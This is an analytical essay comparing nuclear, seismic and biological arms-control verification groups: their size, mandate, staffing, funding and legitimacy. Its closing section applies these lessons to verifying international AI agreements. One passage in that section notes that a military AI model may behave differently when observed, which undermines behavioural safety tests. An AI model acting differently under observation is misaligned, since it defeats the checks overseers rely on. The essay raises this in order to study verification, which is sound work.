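UNSCOM's inspectors learned most of their job after arriving in Iraq. A treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads could hardly start that way, because an inspector would have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. Several groups of states have tried to develop verification methods in advance. Some had two to four members and others were open to dozens, so their results offer some evidence on whether small groups do this work better.

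### Measuring a weapon without seeing it

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to be able to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons, so that other governments could be sure it would never go back into a bomb. Some of the plutonium still had the shape of weapon parts, and the United States and Russia kept its shape, mass and exact composition secret.

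The NPT added a legal problem. Under Article I, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states may not help any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, and under Article II the other parties may not seek or accept such help. The IAEA recruits inspectors from all over the world, and a Brazilian inspector who measured part of an American weapon with ordinary instruments might learn something that the United States had no right to reveal. The NPT does not define what counts as help, and nuclear-armed governments interpret it cautiously. But inspectors from any country can count containers, check seals or search an empty room.

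The three partners' answer was an information barrier, a device that makes a secret measurement and reveals only whether the object passed. For a plutonium weapon part, it works roughly as follows:

1. The hosts put the part, in a closed container, inside a shielded cabinet with radiation detectors.
2. The detectors record gamma rays and neutrons. Each form of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own energies, so their relative strength gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 also emits neutrons in bursts, which indicate how much of it there is.
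3. A computer in the cabinet combines the two results. If the ratio is 0.06 and there are 120 grams of plutonium-240, for example, there must be 2,000 grams of plutonium-239.
4. The computer compares the results with limits that both sides agreed beforehand, such as a ratio below 0.1 (typical of weapons) and a minimum mass.
5. A green or red light shows whether the part passed each test, and the device erases its measurements.

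Neither side can easily trust a device that the other has supplied. The inspectors would worry that the hosts' device was rigged to show a green light whatever it measured, and the hosts would worry that the inspectors' device stored secrets. Once a device has measured a real weapon part, the hosts will not let the inspectors take it apart. One solution is for the hosts to supply several identical devices, from which the inspectors pick one to use and a few others to dismantle.

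Suppose the inspectors pick one of ten devices at random to use and dismantle three of the others. If the hosts rig one device, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it. Rigging more devices raises that chance, but also makes the inspectors more likely to find a rigged one among the three. The hosts do best by rigging two, and even then there is only about a 13 per cent chance that the inspectors will use a rigged device without discovering the tampering. This assumes that the inspectors always recognise a rigged device when they open it, which is difficult with modern computer chips.

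The Trilateral Initiative produced a draft agreement that the United States and Russia could each have signed with the IAEA. A Russian laboratory at Sarov also built an information barrier with American help, but did not demonstrate it until 2009. In September 2002 the three partners announced that they had finished their task, but neither country ever signed the draft. The two countries had not settled how much plutonium to submit or who would pay, and the Bush and Putin governments were less interested in the idea than their predecessors had been.

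### Britain, Norway and the Quad

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in 2009. Norway played Torland, a fictional country dismantling a nuclear bomb, and British officials played inspectors from Luvania, a fictional country without nuclear weapons. Because the bomb was a mock-up, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, the Norwegians could work on every part of it without learning any British secrets.

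The inspectors sealed containers, checked rooms before and after the work, and used an information barrier that Britain and Norway had designed together. In a second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, Norwegians practised inspecting a site under British security rules.

Seals and cameras can show that the object that left a bunker is the one that reached the workshop, but not that it was a warhead. An information barrier only partly solves this problem, because a lump of weapons plutonium in a can might pass the same tests. Britain and Norway are allies, so the exercises offered little evidence about how the procedures would work between states that expected each other to cheat.

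In 2015 the United States and Sweden joined the United Kingdom and Norway in a four-state partnership called the Quad. In its main exercise, at a British air base in October 2017, a multinational team practised monitoring a simulated nuclear weapon. The partnership had two states with nuclear weapons and two without, so it could test what each kind of state needed from the same inspection. However, the Quad did not include Russia or China, so neither was obliged to accept what it devised.

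### A partnership of about thirty

IPNDV tried to include more of the countries that would have to accept such methods. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched it in December 2014. Ten years later it had 31 member countries and the European Union, according to *10 Years of Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bufford, 2024). The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024) counts 30 countries.

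After its first phase, from 2015 to 2017, the partnership judged that a multinational team should be able to monitor the dismantling of warheads while protecting secrets. It then moved on to practical tests. France and Germany ran exercises at a research centre in Jülich in 2019 and 2022, in which inspectors had to make sure nobody diverted nuclear material during a mock dismantling. Specialists tested instruments for measuring nuclear material at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in 2019 and 2023.

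In the third phase the partners worked through two scenarios for an invented nuclear power, Ipinodvia. In one it was limited to 500 warheads, and in the other it reduced its arsenal from 500 to zero. The second is much harder to verify, because even a few hidden warheads matter when a country claims to have none. The European Leadership Network says that proving weapons are absent is one of the subjects that need more work. In 2023 a separate experiment at Menzingen in Switzerland tested ways to confirm that a former military site held no nuclear weapons.

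The partners also propose to pay more attention to methods that don't use radiation measurements or information barriers. They may have concluded that a device that neither side can fully trust is a weak basis for a treaty. They say that no method can give complete certainty and that confidence has to build up over many inspections.

Russia and China sent observers to the first phase but took no part in the later ones. This limits the value of the partnership's central judgement, because Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, has not endorsed it. The methods might work equally well on Russian warheads, but Russian security officials have not had to decide whether to allow them. The third phase was due to end in 2025. That year the European Union told the UN that it was still taking part and welcomed the partnership's contribution.

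### Twenty years of seismology

The most successful group worked under a larger forum that depended on consensus. That forum, which became the Conference on Disarmament, grew from 31 members in 1976 to 40 in 1979 and 65 by 1999. Through most of the Cold War it had little prospect of agreeing on a nuclear test ban, partly because its members disagreed about whether anyone could verify one.

Scientists could detect nuclear tests in the air or under water fairly easily, but an underground explosion looks much like an earthquake. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, Britain proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which was never built. The network would have identified about 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as powerful as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the Soviets expected about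 20 such events a year and the Americans 100.

Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. In July 1976, after Sweden proposed a continuous programme of work, the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to specify a monitoring system made up of a worldwide network of seismic stations, links to exchange their data, and centres to process the data. The group did not have to negotiate a treaty or decide whether one was desirable.

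Participation was open, and scientists from 21 member states and six non-members that the conference had invited attended at least one of the first four sessions. Norway, one of the non-members, provided the group's scientific secretary. Console does not list the Soviet Union at the first session, but Soviet scientists attended later ones, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

Under the original plan, each station would send only a summary of every signal, including its arrival time, strength and frequency. The stations used telex links that carried about 80 bits a second. Full recordings of the ground's movement were far larger, and a country would send them only on request, for events of particular interest.

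The first global trial, in 1984, used only the summaries. In 1986, the year after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings as well, and the second trial, in 1991, included them. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. Better communications and the political change in Moscow both made it possible to exchange the recordings, which suggests the scientific work was less separate from politics than some of its admirers claim.

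The third trial replaced the four centres with one prototype centre in Arlington, which ran continuously from January 1995 to February 2000. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and more than 50 countries took part. The centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events, over 50 a day, most of them natural earthquakes. It recorded India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, but not two much smaller explosions that India announced.

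Negotiations on the CTBT, which had begun in January 1994, drew on the experts' design, and the treaty organisation in Vienna later took over the Arlington software. The Conference on Disarmament, which had sponsored the design, could not adopt the treaty because India blocked consensus in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The Conference has not negotiated another treaty since.

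### Why the seismologists got so far

In January 2018 diplomats and specialists discussed the group's lessons at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. According to the conference report, *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), they attributed the group's success to its long mandate, frequent contact between meetings and stable leadership, with only two chairmen in twenty years. They also thought that having a tested system ready helped the negotiations.

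These explanations are plausible, but many of the people who offer them took part in the group. Console attended from the start, and Dahlman, whose account others often cite, chaired it for its last thirteen years. It is hard to know how much longer the treaty would have taken without the group. Once the Cold War ended and the main nuclear powers wanted a test ban, they could have paid for a crash programme, though it would probably have produced a less reliable network.

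The Wilton Park participants found it much harder to separate science from politics when they discussed on-site inspections. A seismic station can record an explosion on the other side of the world without anyone entering the country where it happened, so the scientists had the part of the problem that required countries to reveal the fewest secrets. Inspectors have to visit the site, so the negotiators argued at length about who could send them and how many votes it would take.

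A group on nuclear disarmament would have a harder subject. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by the London research charity VERTIC, acknowledges that the group's scope would have to be much broader, covering many kinds of materials, equipment and facilities, some of them highly sensitive. VERTIC consulted officials and researchers from Europe and Africa. They wanted a mandate broad enough for states with very different disarmament policies but with clear scientific limits, and those two aims could easily conflict.

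### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 parties but no equivalent of the IAEA or the OPCW. The parties have not agreed on a set of measures for checking compliance, according to VERTIC's *Trust & Verify* (2025). A state that suspects another can call a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council. Cuba called a meeting in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, but the meeting reached no firm conclusion. Russia did both in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it in the Council.

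The UN Secretary-General can also investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, using experts nominated by governments rather than a standing inspectorate. The UN used this mechanism for alleged chemical attacks in Syria in 2013 but has never used it for an alleged biological attack. It covers only the use of weapons, so it gives nobody the right to look for a secret weapons programme.

The Soviet Union built up a huge programme of this kind after joining the convention, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. They made several visits in 1993 and 1994, but the arrangement broke down, largely over access to military sites, even though having only three participants should have made agreement easier.

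In 1991 the convention's members created an expert group, known as VEREX and open to all parties, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific standpoint. The experts assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images and continuous monitoring of factories. They reported in 1993 that none would be sufficient alone but that some combinations could be useful.

VEREX's mandate was about as narrow as the seismologists', but its experts met for only about eighteen months. They mostly compared measures on paper and had no working system to test. Some governments later ran their own trial inspections, but nothing resembled the three global seismic trials.

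In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By 2001 its chairman had a draft of about 200 pages, which provided for declarations, visits, investigations and a new organisation. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk. The other parties saw little point in continuing without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed.

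Participants at Wilton Park blamed the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which they thought was too broad and overloaded the negotiations when verification was not a political priority. The broad mandate probably explains some of the delay, but the American objection would have applied equally to a shorter protocol with the same inspections. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors would have faced the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

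The parties tried again in December 2022 by creating a working group on strengthening the convention. Verification is one of its seven subjects, along with scientific advice, technical assistance and finance. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on two less ambitious mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. In July 2025 VERTIC reported renewed willingness among states to discuss verification. The next review conference is due by 2027.

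### The UN's expert groups

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 175 to none to set up a group of governmental experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The group had 25 members and met for three weeks in 2018 and 2019. A second group held four one-week sessions, beginning in 2021. It could have up to 25 participants, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Together, the two groups therefore had about 35 working days of formal meetings. The seismologists spent about 34 days in session under their first mandate alone, which ended in March 1978, and they did not run a global trial until six years later. Nobody should have expected a comparable technical result from the UN groups. The Wilton Park participants warned in advance that the first group should not be too ambitious and suggested that its greatest success might be that it met.

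The second group's report, the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, covers concepts, training and the idea of a longer-lasting technical group. Russia later pointed out that the experts had not agreed on whether to set up such a group, or even on whether it was useful to develop verification tools before negotiations. It considered this evidence that states had not yet worked out the basic concepts. Supporters could see that as a reason to set up the group, since working out the concepts would be one of its jobs.

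In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to ask states for their views on a technical group on nuclear disarmament verification. The resolution, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), passed with 164 votes in favour, one against and one abstention. At informal meetings the next year, according to VERTIC, participants discussed a panel of about 25 experts who would serve as individuals and come from states with and without nuclear weapons. Some suggested the seismologists' group as a model.

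In autumn 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution by Brazil and Norway to establish the group. The group is to report to the Assembly session that begins in 2029, which may then extend its work. The United States voted against the resolution, citing the cost, but said it shared the goal of stronger verification (United States, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). Egypt voted in favour but warned that the subject could distract from disarmament itself, according to a United Nations transcript.

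The Assembly can create a group by majority vote, but it can't make the United States and Russia, which own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, lend their weapons experts or test sites. Without their help, a group could study seals, cameras and searches of empty buildings, but it would find it much harder to show that an information barrier works on a real warhead.

Smaller expert projects continue alongside the UN process. An Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

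### Size, mandate or timing

| Group | Participants | Main product | Used in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | 2 states and the IAEA | Draft agreement and information barrier | No |
| UK–Norway Initiative, from 2007 | 2 states | Two exercises and information barrier | Not so far |
| Quad, from 2015 | 4 states | Multinational exercise | Not so far |
| IPNDV, from 2014 | 31 states and the EU | Concepts, exercises and measurements | Not so far |
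| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | 27 states in early sessions; over 50 in the last trial | Tested seismic network and data centre | CTBT |
| VEREX, 1992–1993 | Open to all parties | Assessment of 21 measures | Protocol failed |
| UN expert groups, 2018–2019 and 2021–2023 | 25 experts each | Reports | No |

The only group whose work entered a treaty was one of the larger ones, so a small membership is not necessary. But the work was less widely shared than the group's size suggests. A few countries ran the experimental data centres, and the United States hosted the final prototype. Participants at Wilton Park recommended a similar division of labour, with small groups testing methods and reporting back to a larger forum. This lets specialists work quickly and gives other governments a chance to examine the results before they have to accept them.

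A narrow technical mandate helped the seismologists, but political timing explains more of their success, because VEREX and the Trilateral Initiative had narrow technical mandates too. Moscow and Washington stopped testing in the early 1990s and wanted a test-ban treaty, while neither was ready to let the IAEA inspect its weapon parts. But a favourable political period was not enough on its own, since the biological talks took place in the same decade and failed.

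Access to secrets probably explains much of the remaining difference, since governments revealed little by sharing seismic recordings. The seismologists also had an unusually long mandate and the chance to test a complete system. One success is too few to show how much each advantage contributed.

It is also too early to call all the small partnerships failures. The seismologists worked for more than seventeen years before test-ban negotiations began, and Britain and Norway started only in 2007. But the seismologists kept meeting and updating their system, so it was ready when governments wanted it. The Trilateral Initiative stopped in 2002, so negotiators who wanted to use its methods now would have to replace old electronics and train people who had never worked with those methods.

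## Whose findings are accepted: representation, staffing and confidentiality

Inspectors can use an information barrier to confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium, but governments that had no one at the inspection still have to decide whether to believe them. Those governments usually can't repeat the inspection, so they judge the report partly by who wrote it.

Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that state's rival then accuses it. The government believes the rival would make the accusation 90 per cent of the time if the state were cheating, but also 50 per cent of the time if it were not. The accusation should therefore raise the government's estimate only to about 44 per cent. The same finding from an international body that catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest states should raise it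 to 87 per cent. The rival detects more cheating, but its accusations are weaker evidence because it accuses honest states much more often.

The international body's advantage disappears quickly if others doubt its independence. If the neutral government thought there was a one-in-three chance that the body was only repeating the rival's claims, the government's estimate would rise only to 64 per cent. UNSCOM's reported links to American intelligence raised such doubts about its independence.

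### Why consent is not enough

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right, and proposes a standard for the first. An institution can have either without the other. The paper is about institutions that make rules, such as the World Trade Organization. A verification body mainly makes findings, but it also needs governments to have some reason to accept a decision they dislike. A club member, for example, has a reason to follow a rule he thinks is pointless, because he agreed to the club's rules when he joined.

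States that sign a treaty agree to its inspections, but Buchanan and Keohane give several reasons why this consent isn't enough. A government that abuses its citizens can hardly consent on their behalf. A weak state may join because staying out would be too damaging. Officials also make many decisions that nobody specifically agreed to. Iraq, for example, accepted UNSCOM only after losing a war. The 24 states that voted against letting OPCW staff attribute chemical attacks in Syria had joined a convention that did not mention attribution. But requiring every state's agreement would give the worst governments a veto, so Buchanan and Keohane reject that too.

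By their own standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative could match, and act as its own rules and goals require. They cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. An inspectorate that was more lenient with a major donor's ally would have the same fault.

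Outsiders can seldom check any of this, so Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to justify controversial decisions publicly and release the information that critics need. They say an institution that refuses is like a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, since the buyer will reasonably assume that something is wrong.

This standard fits arms control imperfectly. If every democracy supported an inspectorate but Russia and China rejected it, it might have the right to make findings but no access to the most important sites. The used-car comparison also has a limit, because many of an inspectorate's secrets belong to the states it inspects. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, but they want the institution to justify them.

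### What surveys say about acceptance

Researchers who study whether people accept international bodies, including Tallberg and Zürn, commonly distinguish procedure (how a body works) from performance (what it achieves). *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online experiment that tested both with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents first read a sentence praising one quality of an organisation, for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public". A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

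| Quality in the sentence | Average increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Improves democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| Gives members an equal say | 0.256 |

All six increases were statistically significant when the researchers combined the results for the IMF, the UN's work on conflict and the UN's work on climate change. The average increases were modest, equivalent to between one in four and about one in two respondents raising their score by a point. Dellmuth and colleagues expect repeated exposure to have more effect than a single sentence, which is plausible, but they did not test it here.

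In the results for the UN's work on conflict, only openness and the promotion of democracy had significant effects. The effect of openness is awkward for verification bodies, which often can't work in public. But each organisation's results came from fewer observations, so the experiment may have missed effects of the other qualities. It did not directly test expertise or broad membership. The quality closest to broad membership was an equal say, which had the weakest effect overall.

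*Communication about authority and purpose* reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an organisation at once. Information about procedure and performance again changed people's views, and did so more than information about authority or purpose. If this holds for inspectorates, describing how one works would improve its reputation more than describing its mission.

*Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* reports an experiment that tested messages about five international organisations on almost 10,000 residents of three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If a government attacks an inspectorate's finding, the inspectorate may therefore struggle to defend it to that country's public.

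A verification body needs to convince officials even more than the public. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) reports a survey of more than 900 staff members of 35 international organisations in six policy fields. The staff expected better compliance when all member states could take part in decisions and when the organisation could impose material penalties. They did not expect better compliance just because an organisation used outside experts or gathered its own evidence instead of relying on states' reports. These are staff opinions about how governments behave, and they do not show that inspections are useless. Inspections may affect compliance mainly when a finding has consequences.

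Tokhi and colleagues also draw on psychological research suggesting that people who are unsure about a decision judge whether to trust those who made it by how fair the procedure was. Governments that can't see the evidence behind an inspection report are in a similar position.

Few experiments, if any, have asked people who should verify an arms agreement. Peace Research Center Prague's *Public Support for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) reports a survey of 5,002 people in the United States and Europe. More than 85 per cent in each country favoured a new treaty with Russia, although most knew little about arms control. *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) tests how messages from political elites affect this support in NATO countries. Neither finding shows whether people would trust a Russian inspector, an American one or an international team.

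### Choosing and keeping inspectors

The IAEA's statute makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring. Subject to that, the agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for the OPCW but does not mention contributions. It also allows only citizens of its parties to be inspectors.

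Hiring the most competent staff can conflict with geographic balance, as UNSCOM found, because most experienced people come from a few countries. The IAEA reduces this problem by training people from developing countries, but training takes time.

Several organisations believe that multinational teams are more credible. UNMOVIC thought its staff's range of nationalities made accusations of a hidden agenda harder to sustain. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, the diversity of the participants made the results of the warhead exercises in Germany more credible. Both organisations were describing their own work, and nobody compared the multinational teams with teams from one country.

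OPCW staff can generally serve for no more than seven years in total, though the parties have allowed exceptions. The limit opens posts to more nationalities and prevents a small group from running the inspectorate for decades, but it also makes the staff less experienced. If 100 inspectors started at evenly spaced times and each served seven years, about 14 would leave every year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. With 20-year careers, five would leave every year, and the average would be ten years. Inspectors on short contracts also have to think about their next job, which may be with their own government or a company they have inspected.

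Governments sometimes lend specialists to verification bodies and keep paying them, an arrangement the IAEA calls cost-free experts. This helps the agency fill gaps quickly, but only rich states can afford to lend many specialists, so secondment can undo some of the geographical balance that the hiring rules are meant to protect. An expert who will return to a government laboratory may also find it hard to contradict that government. The danger is smaller if borrowed staff develop instruments or train inspectors than if they choose sites and write findings.

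The inspected state also has some control over staffing, because it can refuse particular IAEA inspectors. It can use this right to keep out people it suspects of spying, but also to get rid of good inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there.

### Who pays

International inspectorates get most of their regular budgets from assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues based largely on the size of each member's economy. Some members also make voluntary contributions, often for a particular purpose. The IAEA has long relied on these contributions to develop safeguards equipment, and the OPCW has used a trust fund for its work in Syria.

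Voluntary contributions can pay for urgent work that a governing body is slow to approve, but they can also change priorities without a vote. Suppose members agree to split 80 million euros equally between two tasks, and a few donors then add 20 million for one of them. That task now gets 60 million and the other gets 40 million. The members could move some of their dues to the other task, but the donors might then withdraw their money.

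Assessed contributions reduce this problem but don't remove it. A member of the IAEA or the OPCW normally loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' dues, so the United States would not have lost its OPCW vote solely because of its missing payments in 2026. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people. They cite the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors and therefore had to respect their interests. Even a competent and honest inspectorate in that position might have trouble convincing other members that it was impartial.

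### Who sees the evidence

The standard IAEA safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Detailed information goes to the staff who need it for their work, and the Board can receive specific information about how the agreement is being carried out. The agency can publish a summary if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Most governments therefore have to rely on the staff's reading of the raw evidence.

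Sharing the evidence more widely would let them check that reading, but it could also make the host less cooperative. Suppose a host would open 90 of a site's 100 rooms if only the inspectorate's staff saw the results, but 60 if every member did. If a randomly chosen room contained a banned item, the inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of entering it in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. If half the members would believe a restricted report, three-quarters would need to believe a widely shared one for it to be equally useful. In practice, the host would choose which rooms to close, so the loss of access could do much more harm.

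After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, the OPCW made only some of its findings public. It published a summary confirming Britain's identification of the chemical, but put the name and structure in a classified report that all parties could read. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work contained a chemical used to make BZ, and that this had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Partial secrecy had made it easier to present one detail misleadingly, but the other parties could check the claim against the full report.

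Independent analysis can provide some of the benefits of sharing inspection information more widely. When the OPCW sends samples off-site for analysis under the convention, at least two designated laboratories must test them. Other governments can then rely on agreement between laboratories in different countries without seeing everything the inspectors saw. This works better for a chemical sample, which a laboratory can test again, than for an inspector's impression of a building.

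### Clubs and universal bodies

The moral objection to a small club is that its rules can affect states that had no part in making them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group set conditions for exporting nuclear technology, and countries that want to buy it have no vote on those conditions. They are formally free to refuse, but they may then have to do without the technology. Buchanan and Keohane also warn that democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners, so even a club of only democracies could be unfair to outsiders.

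Supporters of clubs reply that an agreement achieves little until the states with the weapons accept checks on themselves. The INF Treaty put inspectors at Votkinsk because Washington and Moscow agreed to it, and a vote by other countries probably could not have done so. Members that accept demanding inspections can also more easily ask the same of others. This argument gives little support to clubs that mainly restrict outsiders, as export-control groups do.

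Clubs can open their agreements to other states later, but those that join late may have to accept a finished text. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 states eventually joined, but France and China did not, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

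Universal bodies give more states a voice, including states with a poor record on the issue. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's former Human Rights Commission, which lost credibility because notorious abusers were members and Libya chaired it in 2003. Blocs can also use a technical organisation to pursue other disputes. In 1982 a majority at the IAEA's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency for several months. Where every member must agree, a broad membership can weaken the body's work. In 2024, for example, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention failed to agree even on a mechanism for scientific advice.

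Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting alone than from those states dominating an institution. A weak state may therefore do better with an unequal vote in an inspectorate than with none. The survey evidence is only indirectly relevant, but it suggests that participation may matter more to relations between governments than to the public.

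Supporters of universal bodies also argue that findings from such bodies are harder to dismiss as one rival's claim. Russia and China supported the original UN sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and they would probably not have done so on American intelligence alone. Both countries rejected the Board's new finding in 2025. The IAEA still had a broad membership and an international staff, but Russia's and China's relations with the West had become much worse.

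## Which arms-control lessons carry over to AI

An AI agreement could start as a club or a universal body, and the choice depends partly on which states and companies could break it. Past verification bodies also depended on what inspectors could observe, what secrets they might learn, how quickly the rules could change, and who held the evidence. AI resembles nuclear weapons more closely in who could break an agreement than in the other four conditions.

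### Who would have to take part

Companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, on many thousands of specialised chips. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* show that a few companies and countries dominate the industry.

| Part of the industry | Who dominates it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing chips | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip | Stanford HAI |
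| Supplying chips | Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute | Stanford HAI |
| Owning chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Hosting clusters of chips | In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China 15 per cent | Epoch AI |

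According to Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier development. It would still need Taiwan's cooperation, but Taiwan could hardly sign as a state alongside China.

Inspecting only the leading developers would not be enough. Figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million, so if the two estimates are comparable, the five used little more than a third. Chips also cross borders illegally, and according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, trade data are consistent with smugglers having taken more than $3 billion of chips into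 China through Malaysia.

The number of countries that matter to an AI agreement will probably grow. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber skills the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. But even an eight-month gap would give governments little time, and inspectors cannot recall weights once they have been published.

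Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so Washington and Beijing could lengthen the gap by agreeing to restrict publication. It therefore makes sense for an agreement on training the largest models to start with few members and a narrow mandate, and to add other countries as they acquire large data centres. An agreement on how people use existing models would need many more members and a much broader mandate.

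### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how to verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work took place as described and complied with the rules (correctness), and rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and the existence of hidden ones (completeness).

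A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching any other kind of violation but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build one and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think a state could probably defeat the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

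Power sensors would help inspectors check whether a developer has declared all its computing work. The developer declares its training runs, and inspectors repeat parts of them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors add up the compute used by all the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from the power readings. If the declared work accounts for 70 units and the estimate is 90, the developer has to explain the other 20. A small undeclared job could still go undetected within the margin of error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to measurements from an Nvidia H200, but a data centre with many thousands of chips would be much harder to check.

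| Claim | Possible evidence | How well inspectors could check it now |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre contains the declared chips | Inventories and visits | Fairly well, with access |
| There are no large hidden data centres | Satellite images, chip sales, intelligence | Partly; smuggled and scattered chips are a problem |
| Chips did only the declared work | Chip logs, network taps, power sensors | Not reliably |
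| A model passed an agreed test | A confidential test on secure hardware | In small pilots |
| A model will behave safely outside the test | Behavioural tests and study of its internal workings | No generally accepted method |

The last row is the main concern of *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), which argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, used neutron readings to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. No comparable reading shows whether a military AI model would escalate a conflict. Methods for working out how models reach their answers don't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may act differently when observed, as Help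 Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes the broader case against relying on such tests.

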